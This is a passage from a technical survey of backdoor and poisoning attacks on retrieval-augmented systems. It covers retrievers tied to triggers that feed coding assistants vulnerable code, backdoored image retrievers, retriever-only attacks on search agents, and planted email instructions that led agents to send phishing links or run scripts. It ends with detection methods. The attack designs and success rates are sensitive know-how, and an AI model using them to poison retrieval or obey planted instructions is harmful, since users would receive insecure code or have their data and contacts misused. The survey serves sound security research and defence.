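These losses add up to $1-wru$, the draft's shortfall from passing all three stages. Improving a late stage reduces the total only slightly while the earlier scores are low. With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the losses are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.09, so the next revision targets retrieval.

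On agents that mostly ran on GPT-5.4, PipePoison succeeded 73.4% of the time, 19.1 points more than the best earlier attack. This lead is much larger than *Joint-GCG*'s over LIAR. Interference may matter more when the agent rewrites the text between stages, since an attacker can't tell from the original wording what the retriever will receive. But the earlier attacks also construct their text differently, so the 19-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the order of optimization.

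## Backdoored retrieval for code and image generation

In text question answering, a planted passage contains a claim or an instruction, which the generator may reject. Coding assistants and some image generators instead use retrieved items as examples to adapt. If they copy those examples closely enough, an attacker who controls retrieval might not need to steer the generator.

### A word in the request and a name in the code

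VenomRACG is a retriever backdoor for coding assistants. Tian Li, Bo Lin and colleagues described it in December 2025 in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. The attacker picks a common word, such as "file", and tries to make the retriever return code with a security flaw for requests containing it. The three words in the main tests each appeared in 6–8% of requests, so ordinary programmers would set off the backdoor without knowing it.

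The backdoor links a chosen word in the request to an unusual variable name in the planted code. To create this link, Tian Li and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, an encoder for text and code, on descriptions paired with matching Python functions, using the standard contrastive loss. When a description contained the chosen word, they gave one variable in its function the unusual name.

When the researchers renamed the variable whose replacement changed the function's vector most, a planted snippet later reached the top ten for 64% of requests containing "file", compared with 28% when they renamed a variable similar to the new name. They argue that a disruptive change forces the encoder to learn the link directly, because the function's ordinary meaning can't explain the match.

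The attacker can do this training without any vulnerable code and prepare the planted items later, as with BiasRAG. Tian Li and colleagues took real vulnerable functions from open-source projects, put the unusual name in each, and planted ten of them, less than 0.05% of a knowledge base of about 22,000 functions. The same ten snippets had to serve every request containing the word, so most of them probably had little to do with the programmer's task.

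### From the top ten to the finished program

The generator received ten snippets per request. The table shows how often those ten included at least one planted snippet, and then how often the generated program was vulnerable. A language model judged the programs and counted any security flaw, whether or not it came from the planted code. In the first three rows, the attacker knew the contents of the knowledge base. In the next three, the attacker chose snippets using other public code.

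| Word, attacker's knowledge | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Vulnerable, GPT-4o | Vulnerable, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "given", known | 10.8% | 36.6% | 51.2% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| "file", known | 17.6% | 50.0% | 63.7% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| "get", known | 11.8% | 38.6% | 51.2% | 33.9% | 32.4% |
| "given", unknown | 16.4% | 51.3% | 66.1% | 41.4% | 38.7% |
| "file", unknown | 12.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 29.5% | 24.4% |
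| "get", unknown | 11.0% | 42.1% | 53.5% | 29.5% | 32.9% |
| No attack | – | – | – | 17.6% | 7.6% |

The abstract highlights a 51% retrieval rate in the top five and vulnerable code from GPT-4o in over 40% of cases. Both figures come from the fourth row, and the figures in the other five rows are mostly lower.

On average, a planted snippet reached the top ten for 57% of requests, but only about 35% of the programs were vulnerable. Some of those would have been vulnerable without the attack. If $r$ is the retrieval rate, $b$ the background rate of vulnerable code and $c$ the rate when a planted snippet is present, the overall rate is

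$$v=rc+(1-r)b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{v-(1-r)b}{r}$$

With the no-attack rates as the background, $c$ is about 48% for GPT-4o and 55% for DeepSeek-R1.

Those background rates are probably too low. Tian Li and colleagues also tested an older attack, BadCode, which got a planted snippet into the top ten for only 1.5% of requests on average, yet 23% of GPT-4o's programs and 21% of DeepSeek-R1's were vulnerable. That few planted snippets can't explain DeepSeek-R1's jump from 8% to 21%. Requests containing the chosen words may call for riskier code than the requests in the no-attack test. With BadCode's rates as the background, $c$ is about 45% for both generators, and VenomRACG adds 12–13 percentage points to the share of vulnerable programs, instead of 17 and 27.

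The judge adds more uncertainty. Two people reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's programs and found that the judge had caught 71% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 23% of the safe ones. These rates would fit a sample with 52 flawed programs, where the judge flagged 37 of them and 11 safe ones, or 48% of the total. The table gives 29.5% for the same condition, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the comparisons between attacks are more informative than the exact rates.

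Many planted snippets were retrieved but had no effect, possibly because the generator often also received a safe function that did what the programmer wanted, while the planted one was written for another task. The knowledge base came from the same test set as the requests, so it contained a correct function for each one, and the retriever usually ranked that function near the top for ordinary requests. VenomRACG also adds nothing to the planted snippet to make the generator more likely to use it. The study doesn't report vulnerability rates separately for requests that retrieved a planted snippet, so this explanation remains untested.

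Planting more snippets makes it more likely that one is retrieved. With 100 planted, still under 0.5% of the knowledge base, at least one ranked in the top ten results for 92% of "file" requests. Tian Li and colleagues don't report how much vulnerable code this produced.

### Code that matches the task

Experiments with unaltered retrievers show more clearly how the generator handles a flawed example. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the generator a single retrieved function. They assumed the attacker knew each request and could plant one vulnerable function to match it. A dense retriever returned a vulnerable function for 38% of requests. The share of generated programs that were vulnerable rose from 26% to 42% for GPT-4o and from 29% to 48% for CodeLlama.

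By the same calculation as before, a vulnerable example led to a vulnerable program 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 79% for CodeLlama. The rates for the other two models were 60% and 75%. These rates are higher than VenomRACG's, as expected when the flawed example fits the task and the prompt contains no competing examples.

The generators also seem to have copied heavily from the retrieved examples. The knowledge base held a secure version of every requested function. GPT-4o's programs scored 0.75 for similarity to that version when the dense retriever chose the example, but 0.18 when BM25, which matches words, chose it. Poisoning barely changed these scores. A vulnerable function can be almost identical to its repaired version, so close copying preserves both the useful behaviour and the flaw.

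In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) started from safe functions and added a chosen weakness to each while keeping its purpose and structure. They planted 85 such snippets, one per expected task, in a knowledge base of about 12,000 entries. All 85 ranked in the top three search results for their requests. The generated program contained the chosen weakness in 80–93% of cases, depending on which of three small open models wrote it.

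Of the coding experiments, this one comes closest to the generator simply passing on whatever is retrieved, but Gadey and colleagues added comments to the snippets that falsely described the code as safe, partly so that the generator would reproduce it with less scrutiny. The 80–93% figure therefore reflects both a well-matched example and a misleading description.

These attacks need no altered retriever because the attacker can anticipate the task. A backdoored retriever is more useful when the attacker can't. Lin and colleagues also planted code without knowing the requests, and had to add vulnerable functions equal to 20% of the knowledge base before 9% of the top-ranked results were vulnerable. With ten planted snippets in total, VenomRACG got one ranked first for 11–18% of requests containing its chosen word. The retrievers and test sets differ, but VenomRACG used far less planted code.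 However, the generator is less likely to copy snippets meant for many tasks.

### BadRDM: tying a trigger to four images

A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. A retrieval-augmented diffusion model also receives database images that resemble the prompt, which lets a smaller generator produce good results. The usual retriever is CLIP, which has one encoder for text and another for images and gives matching text and images similar vectors.

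*Retrievals Can Be Detrimental* (Fang, Sui et al., 2026), first posted in January 2025, describes BadRDM, a backdoor for retrieval-augmented diffusion models. The attacker publishes an altered retriever with its image database and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. If a prompt for an egg frying in a pan contains the trigger, the user might get an image of a rooster on the grass.

When the target is a written description, the attacker generates several images of it with another model and adds the four best matches to the database, which held 20 million images in the experiments. When the target is a category, such as pelicans, the attacker can use the four images already in the database that a classifier assigns to that category with the highest confidence.

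Training then moves triggered prompts towards those images. The poisoning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{poi}}$, is the usual contrastive loss, with the average vector of the four images as the match and other images, including the one that belongs to the original prompt, as the mismatches. Training therefore compares the attacker's images directly with the genuine match, which TrojanRAG's random mismatches seldom included.

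A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$, is CLIP's normal objective, which keeps clean captions close to their own images and away from others. The attacker minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{poi}}$ and updates only the text encoder. This makes training more stable and leaves the database images' vectors unchanged.

The experiments used four retrieved images per prompt. An attack on a category succeeded if a classifier assigned the generated image to that category. An attack on a description succeeded if a vision-language model judged that the image matched it.

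| Measure | Target category | Target description |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, no attack | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| ASR, best of three adapted earlier attacks | 62.1% | 68.9% |
| ASR, BadRDM | 90.9% | 96.4% |
| FID on clean prompts, no attack | 20.7 | 22.1 |
| FID on clean prompts, BadRDM | 19.1 | 21.6 |

FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Clean performance improved slightly, probably because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$ gave the retriever extra training on ordinary captions.

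### How much the planted images matter

For target descriptions, nearly 90% of the images retrieved for triggered prompts were planted. This is a share of images, while the 96.4% is a share of prompts, so the two can't be combined into a pass-through rate.

| Version, with a description as the target | ASR |
|---|---|
| Four planted images | 96.4% |
| One planted image | 89.6% |
| Same retriever, clean database | 81.2% |
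| Trained towards one existing image | 82.8% |
| Without the clean loss | 96.7% |

The attack keeps most of its effect without planted images, because the altered encoder moves a triggered prompt close to the target and a database of 20 million images already contains many rainy streets. This also explains why the attack still worked when the system retrieved 32 images, of which at most four could be planted. The other images show much the same thing as the planted ones, whereas in text question answering, extra passages often contradict the planted ones.

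Removing the clean loss hardly changed the ASR but hurt ordinary use, worsening CLIP-FID, a version of FID based on CLIP's vectors, from 3.7 to 6.8. Fang and colleagues argue that a clean retriever with a poisoned database would fail because nothing would connect the trigger to the images. They didn't test this, but the argument is stronger for BadRDM than it would be for TrojanRAG, because BadRDM's images have nothing to do with the original prompt, while TrojanRAG's planted passages discuss the user's question.

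They also tried a diffusion model that receives only the retrieved images and not the prompt. The ASR was 95.5%, almost the same as with both inputs. The paper's description suggests that the altered text encoder also produces the prompt vector for the diffusion model. If so, both inputs would point towards the attacker's target and give the generator little information about the egg the user requested, which could explain why including the prompt barely changes the ASR.

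### A less favourable test

BadRDM did much worse as a baseline in a later paper, *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (CVPR 2026), where its targets were written descriptions. Retrieval succeeded about 70% of the time, but generation only 38–40%. If the generation figures cover only prompts with successful retrieval, the end-to-end success rate was about 27–28%.

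The paper attributes such failures to a conflict between the retrieved images and the user's prompt. This explanation fits if its diffusion models received the prompt through an unaltered encoder, but other differences could also be responsible. Its database had 50,000 images instead of 20 million, so a retrieval that narrowly missed its target would have found fewer similar images. The reproduction may also have been weaker than the original. It reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts from 62–66% to 53–55%, whereas Fang and colleagues found no loss of clean performance.

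The same paper proposes JOB, an attack that leaves both models unchanged and tunes the trigger for retrieval and generation together. It raised retrieval success to 74–78% and generation success to 53–57%. Generation success rose more, which suggests that the trigger's wording can reduce the conflict. For instance, a trigger that describes part of the target gives the diffusion model a prompt that matches the planted images.

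### What the generator can check

Self-correction often keeps false passages from misleading the generator in question answering, but it has fewer cues to use when the planted item is a vulnerable function. The function does what the programmer asked, so the generator has to recognize the flaw itself.

Some generators can avoid copying planted flaws when the prompt includes security advice. When Gadey and colleagues tested their attack on a system that adds such advice, the success rate fell from 80–93% to 40–71%. For the model with the highest rates, 84 of the 85 planted snippets still reached the generator, so almost all of the drop happened during generation. The effect also depended on the flaw, with nine of ten cross-site scripting attacks still succeeding but only two of five command injection attacks. These samples are small, but they suggest that a general ability to write code doesn't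 protect a model from copying a particular mistake.

Diffusion models have no comparable check. A picture of a rooster isn't false, so the only sign that it is wrong is that the user asked for something else. The low success rates in the CVPR study suggest that a prompt can limit the influence of the retrieved images when it reaches the generator intact. Users are also more likely to notice an image attack than a coding attack, since anyone can see a rooster where an egg should be, while a programmer may run vulnerable code for years without noticing the flaw.

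## What a joint attack gains over attacking one stage

Joint attacks usually beat the single-stage attacks that researchers compare them with, but that alone doesn't show that coordinating the stages helped. An attack has to pass both stages, so any improvement at one makes an improvement at the other more valuable, even if the two aren't coordinated.

### A test for coordination

Let $r$ be the chance that the retriever returns the planted passage, and $g$ the chance that the generator then gives the attacker's output. If that output never appears otherwise, the attack success rate (ASR) is $r\times g$. Suppose two attackers are unaware of each other's work. One alters the retriever and raises $r$ from 0.2 to 0.95, and the other rewrites the passage and raises $g$ from 0.4 to 0.9.

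| | Original passage ($g=0.4$) | Rewritten passage ($g=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original retriever ($r=0.2$) | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Altered retriever ($r=0.95$) | 0.38 | 0.855 |

Altering the retriever alone adds 0.30 to the success rate, and rewriting the passage alone adds 0.10. If these gains were additive, both changes together would raise the rate from 0.08 to 0.48. The actual rate is 0.855. The extra 0.375 looks like an interaction, even though nobody adapted either stage to the other. In general, this surplus is $(r_1-r_0)(g_1-g_0)$, which is positive whenever both changes help.

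Coordination proper requires $r$ or $g$ to change because of how the attacker designed the other stage. A ratio of the four rates tests for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{both}}\times\text{ASR}_{\text{neither}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{retriever only}}\times\text{ASR}_{\text{passage only}}}$$

In the example, $\kappa=(0.855\times0.08)/(0.38\times0.18)=1$, as expected for two unrelated changes. A value above 1 means the stages reinforce each other, and a value below 1 means they interfere. Suppose the rewriting moved the passage's vector, so that the altered retriever returned it only 60% of the time. The combined rate would be 0.54 and $\kappa$ would be 0.63. Because 0.54 still exceeds the 0.48 from adding the separate gains, a researcher who compared only those two figures would report synergy despite the interference.

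In real experiments, a generator may give the attacker's output without seeing a planted passage, as ChatGLM did 57% of the time in one TrojanRAG test. If this happens with probability $b$, the success rate becomes $b+r(g-b)$, and the ratio has to use the excess over $b$.

Most attacks also plant several passages, and a single $r$ then hides how many of them get through. If $P_m$ is the chance that exactly $m$ planted passages reach the top-k, and $g_m$ the success rate when they do,

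$$\text{ASR}=\sum_{m\ge1}P_m\,g_m$$

Suppose a generator gives the false answer 40% of the time after reading one planted passage and 90% of the time after reading five. A retriever that returns five planted passages instead of one raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, even though both retrievers deliver at least one. *Joint-GCG* also reports a strong correlation between a planted passage's rank and the attack's success. A retriever that returns more planted passages or ranks them higher can therefore raise the measured $g$ without any coordination between the two stages.

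### Changing only the retriever

*Backdoor in the Loop*, from September 2026, tests how much an attacker can do through the retriever alone. The victim installs an altered retriever checkpoint and uses it to search an ordinary Wikipedia corpus with an unaltered search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent writes its own queries and decides when to stop, but the retriever receives the user's original question along with each query, so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever in every round.

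In the targeted attack, the trigger made the retriever return the Pavia Cathedral article in every round of search for 99.8–100% of questions. The table shows how answer quality (word-overlap F1) and search length changed. All the figures come from backdoored retrievers.

| Questions and retriever | F1, no trigger | F1, trigger | Rounds, no trigger | Rounds, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 57.0 | 28.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
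| HotpotQA, Contriever | 56.6 | 26.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 71.2 | 48.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 71.5 | 46.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, and the agent ran almost one extra round of search. The longer search was a side effect, since training had targeted only the article's ranking.

These tests inserted the trigger word into the questions but didn't run the original retriever on the same altered questions, so the added word itself could account for a small part of the loss. The test on 90 questions that already contained the word "author" gave both the original and backdoored retrievers identical text, and F1 still fell sharply with the backdoored one. That test used another version of the attack, which promotes irrelevant passages instead of a chosen article.

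With inserted triggers, promoting irrelevant passages lowered scores by 18.8 to 30.9 points, about as much as promoting the cathedral. Most of the damage in both versions may therefore come from the agent no longer seeing the relevant evidence, whatever replaces it. On TriviaQA, the agent still gave exactly the right answer to 41 to 43% of triggered questions, perhaps from its own knowledge or from the other passages in the top three.

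A third version trains the retriever to return passages that keep the agent searching. At its strongest setting, the trigger raised the average number of rounds by 78–88% and the length of the final context by 81–87%, which increases the operator's computing costs. Answer F1 fell by 24–29 points. This version also leaves the agent and the corpus unchanged.

This attacker can't introduce a new claim, because a retriever only ranks the documents it has. If no document says that nuclear testing caused an earthquake, no ranking can put that statement in the prompt, and the chance of that particular answer stays close to $b$. In one published example, the agent was asked about the president's transport helicopter and answered "Leonardo da Vinci", a name that appears in the cathedral article. The wrong answer may well have come from the promoted document, but it would be useless to someone who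 wanted people to believe a particular falsehood about helicopters.

An attacker could partly get around this limit by promoting a mistake, an outdated page or a statement that misleads out of context, all of which a large corpus contains. *Backdoor in the Loop* doesn't test this, and it reports no success rate for a false answer chosen in advance. The attacker still has to plant a passage for any claim that the corpus doesn't already contain.

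### Changing only the corpus

Attackers who only plant passages can write any claim they like, but they need a retriever they don't control to select it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) solved this with two-part passages. In the black-box version, each passage was a copy of the target question followed by a short false text written by GPT-4. They planted five passages per question among 2.7 million to 8.8 million genuine ones.

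Their comparison with simpler attacks tests each part on its own, so it is one of the few published experiments that resemble the two-by-two table. The generator was PaLM 2, and the system retrieved five passages. Each pair of numbers gives the ASR, then the share of the five retrieved passages that the attacker wrote.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% / 100% | 6% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
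| False text only | 69% / 48% | 100% / 99% | 57% / 36% |
| Both | 97% / 96% | 99% / 100% | 91% / 89% |

Copies of the question alone always filled the top five but almost never produced the false answer. On HotpotQA, the false text worked just as well without the question. On the other two datasets, adding the question raised the success rate by 28 and 34 points, but retrieval improved enough to explain these gains without any coordination. With the false text alone on Natural Questions, an average of 2.4 planted passages reached the generator. The share of questions that received at least one could be anywhere from 69%, the success rate itself, to 100%, so $g$ could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1. With both parts, $g$ was at least 0.97. These ranges overlap, so the table can't show whether copying the question also made the generator more likely to follow the planted text, as Zou and colleagues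 suspect it sometimes did.

In the white-box version, tuning the first part against the retriever may interfere with the attack on the generator. On MS MARCO with LLaMA-2-13B, the tuning raised the share of planted texts in the top five results from 89% to 94%, but the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 74%. The changes for the other seven generators were much smaller, and some were increases, so the drop may be specific to this model.

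PoisonedRAG is now mainly of historical interest, and newer models have long since replaced its generators. It also left open the harder case of planted commands, which don't resemble the question.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, deals with that case. Without help, their planted instructions never reached the top five in any of 11 standard retrieval datasets. They then searched for a short string of tokens $x$ to place in front of the instruction $a$, maximizing

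$$f(x)=\cos\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\Vert\,a)\big)$$

where $E$ is the embedding model (the retriever's encoder) and $\Vert$ joins two pieces of text. The search needs only the vectors that the model returns, so it also works on commercial embedding models whose parameters are secret.

One planted passage with a string of five to ten tokens achieved near-perfect retrieval on seven of the datasets. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, and reaching 80–90% on them typically took about 15 tokens. On a dataset of financial questions, the planted passage ranked in the top five 100% of the time with seven of the eight embedding models and 90% with the eighth. Larger and newer models were no more resistant than small ones. All these rates are multiples of ten, so the test may have used only ten questions per model, but the pattern across models is clear.

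How hard a dataset was to attack depended on its genuine passages, because a planted passage enters the top five only if it scores higher than the fifth-best genuine passage. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. Corpus size had no visible effect.

Chang and colleagues tuned each attack string for one question and one embedding model. Strings tuned on the seven other models reached the top five results of OpenAI's model only 0–30% of the time. They also didn't test systems that combine vectors with word matching or that re-rank the results with a second model.

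### Is a retriever backdoor still worth the trouble?

If planted text alone can achieve near-100% retrieval, altering the retriever seems to add little. A retriever that always returns the planted text can raise the attack's success rate by at most $(1-r_0)\,g$, where $r_0$ is the retrieval rate without the alteration and $g$ is the success rate once the text is retrieved. With $r_0=0.95$ and $g=0.9$, that is 4.5 percentage points. To gain this, the attacker has to get a victim to install the altered retriever. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes this level of access as often unrealistic, particularly where developers use closed or widely trusted retrievers.

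The objection is sound if the attacker wants a false answer to one predictable question. A backdoor is more useful when the questions are unknown, because one association can cover every question that contains the trigger. A passage tuned for one question costs as little as $0.21 to produce on a commercial model, but covering a thousand questions could take a thousand passages, and the attacker would have to guess all the questions first. Clop and Teglia's backdoor covered a whole topic with a single instruction passage. Not every altered retriever has this advantage, since DisarmRAG also works question by question.

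A backdoor also lets the attacker write natural text instead of tuned strings, which look odd. In DisarmRAG, for example, the altered retriever can return a plainly worded passage.

Finally, a backdoor can stay inactive until its trigger appears, whereas a passage tuned to a question is retrieved for everyone who asks it. Attackers can get some of this selectivity from text alone, as Phantom does, but less reliably. In the benchmark's tests, passages from its version of Phantom almost never reached the top five results.

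Altering the retriever therefore improves an attack's coverage and selectivity more than its success rate on a given question. Most studies report only the success rate, which understates the usefulness of retriever backdoors when questions are unpredictable and overstates it when they are predictable.

### Comparing the joint designs

The table gives one result, usually a favourable one, for each main design. The last column shows whether the study isolated the contribution of one stage.

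| Design | Result | What the figure measures | Stage isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanRAG, by Cheng and colleagues | 90% | Answers containing the target text (Natural Questions, Vicuna) | None |
| DisarmRAG, by Dai and colleagues | 94% | Answers with the false claim and without the correct one (Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini) | Retriever, in part |
| CareAttack, by Liu and colleagues | 86% | Answers containing the false claim (Natural Questions, LLaMA-7B) | Retriever |
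| Topic backdoor, by Clop and Teglia | 100% | Answers containing a coupon code (nutrition, HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B) | Retriever, in part |
| BiasRAG, by Bagwe and colleagues | 90% | Increase in answers containing a listed word (BOLD) | Both, with doubtful untriggered scores |
| VenomRACG, by Tian Li and colleagues | 41% | Programs with any security flaw (GPT-4o) | None |
| BadRDM, by Fang and colleagues | 96% | Images matching the target description | Database |
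| *PR-Attack* | 93% | Answers containing the false claim (Natural Questions, Vicuna) | None |
| *PIDP-Attack* | 98% | Answers giving the false claim, averaged over models and datasets | Both, in part |
| BALD-RAG, by Jiao and colleagues | 35.5% | Dangerous driving decisions (trash-bin scene) | Generator |
| Phantom, by Chaudhari and colleagues | 88% | Hostile answers ("Xbox", Vicuna) | Generator |
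| *Joint-GCG* | 92% | Answers containing the false claim (Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B) | Joint tuning itself |
| *AgentPoison* | 63% | Harmful final effects, averaged over three agents | Each part of the objective |

These numbers don't provide a fair ranking of the designs because the attackers have very different access. Some replace a model, some supply the prompt, and others can only submit text. BALD-RAG has the lowest figure because its trash-bin scene was too ordinary to retrieve reliably. VenomRACG's 41% includes programs that would have been insecure without the attack.

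PoisonedRAG's results depend heavily on the experimental conditions. Several later studies used its black-box version as a baseline, and the table lists its success rates on Natural Questions.

| Study | Generator | Planted passages per question | Conditions | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | Original test | 97% |
| Chang and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 1 | Same setting, fewer passages | 58% |
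| Dai and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 5 | System asks for a short answer | 91% |
| The benchmark | GPT-4o mini | 5 | A language model judges the answers | 62% |
| Dai and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 5 | System asks the model to check its sources | 39% |
| The benchmark | GPT-4o mini | 5 | Many more correct passages in the corpus | 3% |

The same attack's results range from 97% to 3%, a wider spread than between the best and worst designs in the previous table. With the same generator, cutting the planted passages from five to one lowers the result by 39 points. In the tests with results of 97%, 62% and 39%, planted passages made up 96% of the top five, so nearly all the variation among those three must come from the generator, its instructions and the scoring. In the last row, retrieval was also much less successful, with planted passages making up only 19% of the top five.

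Scoring rules have a smaller but consistent effect. Zou and colleagues compared their rule, which counts any answer containing the target text as a successful attack, with human judgement on Natural Questions. The rule gave higher figures for most models, by up to eight points. The gap would probably be wider for generators whose answers dispute the retrieved text.

The main TrojanRAG tests and all the PR-Attack tests used small models from 2024 or earlier, which may have been unusually easy to fool. But newer models aren't uniformly harder to fool. In the benchmark, PoisonedRAG's success rate against ten generators, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, varied only from 54% to 76%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted planted instructions better than most, giving the attacker's answer 65% of the time compared with 94% for GPT-4o mini.

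### What the better-controlled experiments found

TrojanRAG did not test the poisoned corpus with an unaltered retriever, and PR-Attack did not test a passage and a prompt that had been tuned separately, so neither study can measure the effect of coordination. VenomRACG has a similar gap because it did not test the same planted snippets with an unaltered retriever.

CareAttack's experiments isolate the effect of editing the retriever, because the planted passages were the same before and after the edit. The edit helped the attack most where the original retriever had returned few of those passages. The product of $r$ and $g$ predicts this pattern when only retrieval improves, so the results can be explained without assuming that the stages were adapted to each other.

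DisarmRAG's headline comparison, 94% against 48% for the best corpus attack, changes both the instruction and the retriever. Its comparison with text tuned to match the question is more informative. Both versions of the instruction reached the generator every time, so $r$ was the same, but the plain wording succeeded 11 points more often than the tuned wording. Editing the retriever meant the text no longer had to match the question, so the attack could use the wording that the generator followed more often. This is coordination in the strict sense, though the test had only 100 questions.

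The benchmark includes a similar comparison for corpus attacks. In a version of Natural Questions with a moderate number of extra correct passages, PoisonedRAG's passages made up 48% of the top five, and the attack succeeded 11% of the time. Passages from one version of CorruptRAG made up 40%, and that attack succeeded 50% of the time. The generator and corpus were the same, so the difference comes from how much each retrieved passage affected the answer. When there is good competing evidence, an attacker may gain more from improving the text of the passages than from getting more of them retrieved.

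Experiments found smaller gains from joint tuning. When *Joint-GCG* and the alternating attack LIAR used similar numbers of gradients, tuning for both models at once gained less than one point on average. In *AgentPoison*, dropping the term that represented the language model slightly raised the average success rate. The case for a joint gain is stronger in *PIDP-Attack*, but only because the attack's parts depend on each other by design.

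The most direct evidence that one stage's design can affect the other comes from Chang and colleagues. They planted one email in a real company's archive and asked agents ten ordinary questions about its contents. In one condition, they placed the malicious instruction directly into the agent's context, which sets $r$ to 1. In others, they added either a tuned string or that string plus a copy of the question to get the instruction retrieved. The table includes only cases where the retriever returned the email every time, so any difference within a row comes from the generator's response.

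| Harmful action and model | Instruction alone | With tuned string | With string and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a phishing link, GPT-4o | 77% | 66% | 84% |
| Forwards a self-copying message, GPT-4o mini | 83% | 46% | 64% |
| Emails every contact, GPT-4o mini | 47% | 58% | 84% |
| Runs a script, GPT-4o mini | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Runs a script in a team of agents, GPT-4o | 58% | 72% | 80% |
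| Runs a script in a team of agents, GPT-4o mini | 54% | 42% | 36% |

Text added only for the retriever changed the response by as much as 37 points in either direction. The standard deviations across the five repetitions were 4 to 23 points, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the larger ones suggest that $g$ depends on how the attacker achieves retrieval. Nobody had tuned the added text for the generator, and its effect was unpredictable. In the team of agents, it made GPT-4o more likely to run the script and GPT-4o mini less likely. To exploit this dependence, an attacker would have to test the complete passage on the victim's generator or a close substitute.

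## Detecting and removing a joint backdoor

A defender can check the retriever, the passages it returns or the answer the generator writes, and can search the logs after something has gone wrong. Each check covers only part of a joint attack. Testing the retriever does not show whether a passage is false, and filtering passages leaves an altered retriever in place. Many defences are also designed for cases where only the corpus is poisoned and the retriever has not been altered.

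### Looking for a trigger in the retriever

A retriever backdoor works by moving the vectors of questions that contain the trigger, which can make the backdoor detectable. *Backdoor in the Loop* adapts several backdoor detectors, most of them designed for classifiers, to look for this movement. Each detector scores every question, and a good detector gives triggered questions different scores from the rest.

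Spectral Signatures takes the vectors of many questions and finds the direction $v_1$ along which they vary most. With $e_x$ for the vector of question $x$ and $\bar e$ for the average, the score is

$$a(x)=\big((e_x-\bar e)\cdot v_1\big)^2$$

If the backdoor pushes triggered questions far enough to one side, $v_1$ will point that way and those questions will score highly. Activation Clustering divides the vectors into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Neither method requires the defender to know the trigger, but both need a sample that includes triggered questions.

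Trigger reconstruction can work without such a sample. The defender searches for an artificial token $u$ that moves questions a long way in the suspect retriever but not in a clean reference model. If $D_\theta(x,u)$ is one minus the cosine between the vectors of $x$ with and without $u$, the search minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\theta}(x,u)-\alpha\,D_{\theta_0}(x,u)\big]+0.01\,\Omega(u)$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ are the weights of the suspect and reference retrievers, and $\Omega$ keeps $u$ close in length to a real token's vector. The detector then flags questions that contain a word similar to $u$. This requires access to the suspect's weights and a reference model that the defender trusts.

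Other detectors insert harmless words into a question and measure how much the results change. If the question contains a trigger that always brings up the same article, the results should change unusually little.

The main test used 1,000 questions from the MuSiQue dataset, 30 of which contained the trigger word "author". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered question scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives the average distance of AUROC from 50%, which can be at most 50 points.

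| Detector | Backdoor promoting irrelevant passages | Backdoor promoting the cathedral article |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Activation Clustering | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| Trigger reconstruction, two sets of runs | 38.2 and 40.0 | 25.0 and 26.7 |
| Change in the top results | 44.6 | 34.0 |
| Mixing halves of different questions | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| Change in the question's vector | 11.4 | 6.3 |

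The measure used for these results ignores direction, so a detector can score well even when it ranks clean questions as more suspicious than triggered ones. For the cathedral backdoor, Activation Clustering's average AUROC was 68%, only 18 points above chance, while its average distance from chance was 35 points. If the distance was about the same in both directions, roughly a quarter of the runs had the ranking reversed. A defender without labelled examples wouldn't know which runs those were.

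There is also no result for an unaltered retriever. Questions about authors resemble one another, so an unaltered encoder may also group them together, and some of the separation could come from their topic. The tests measure whether a detector can pick out triggered questions, but a developer choosing a model to download needs to know whether it has a backdoor. *Backdoor in the Loop* also shows that an attacker can weaken several of these signals before releasing the retriever while keeping the backdoor active.

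Trigger reconstruction would not find a single token $u$ that exposes DisarmRAG, because the backdoor responds to a handful of particular questions. Dai and colleagues consider detection by this method nearly impossible, though they don't report a test. They did examine the retriever's weights, because backdoors in language models can concentrate a weight matrix's strength in a few directions. By this measure, the edited retriever was almost identical to the original.

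Subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones would have been simpler and might have revealed more. It would show that only certain layers had changed and the change had low rank. This works only if the defender knows which model the checkpoint came from. Honest publishers also release fine-tuned variants, so a difference would be a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

### Trying to train the backdoor out

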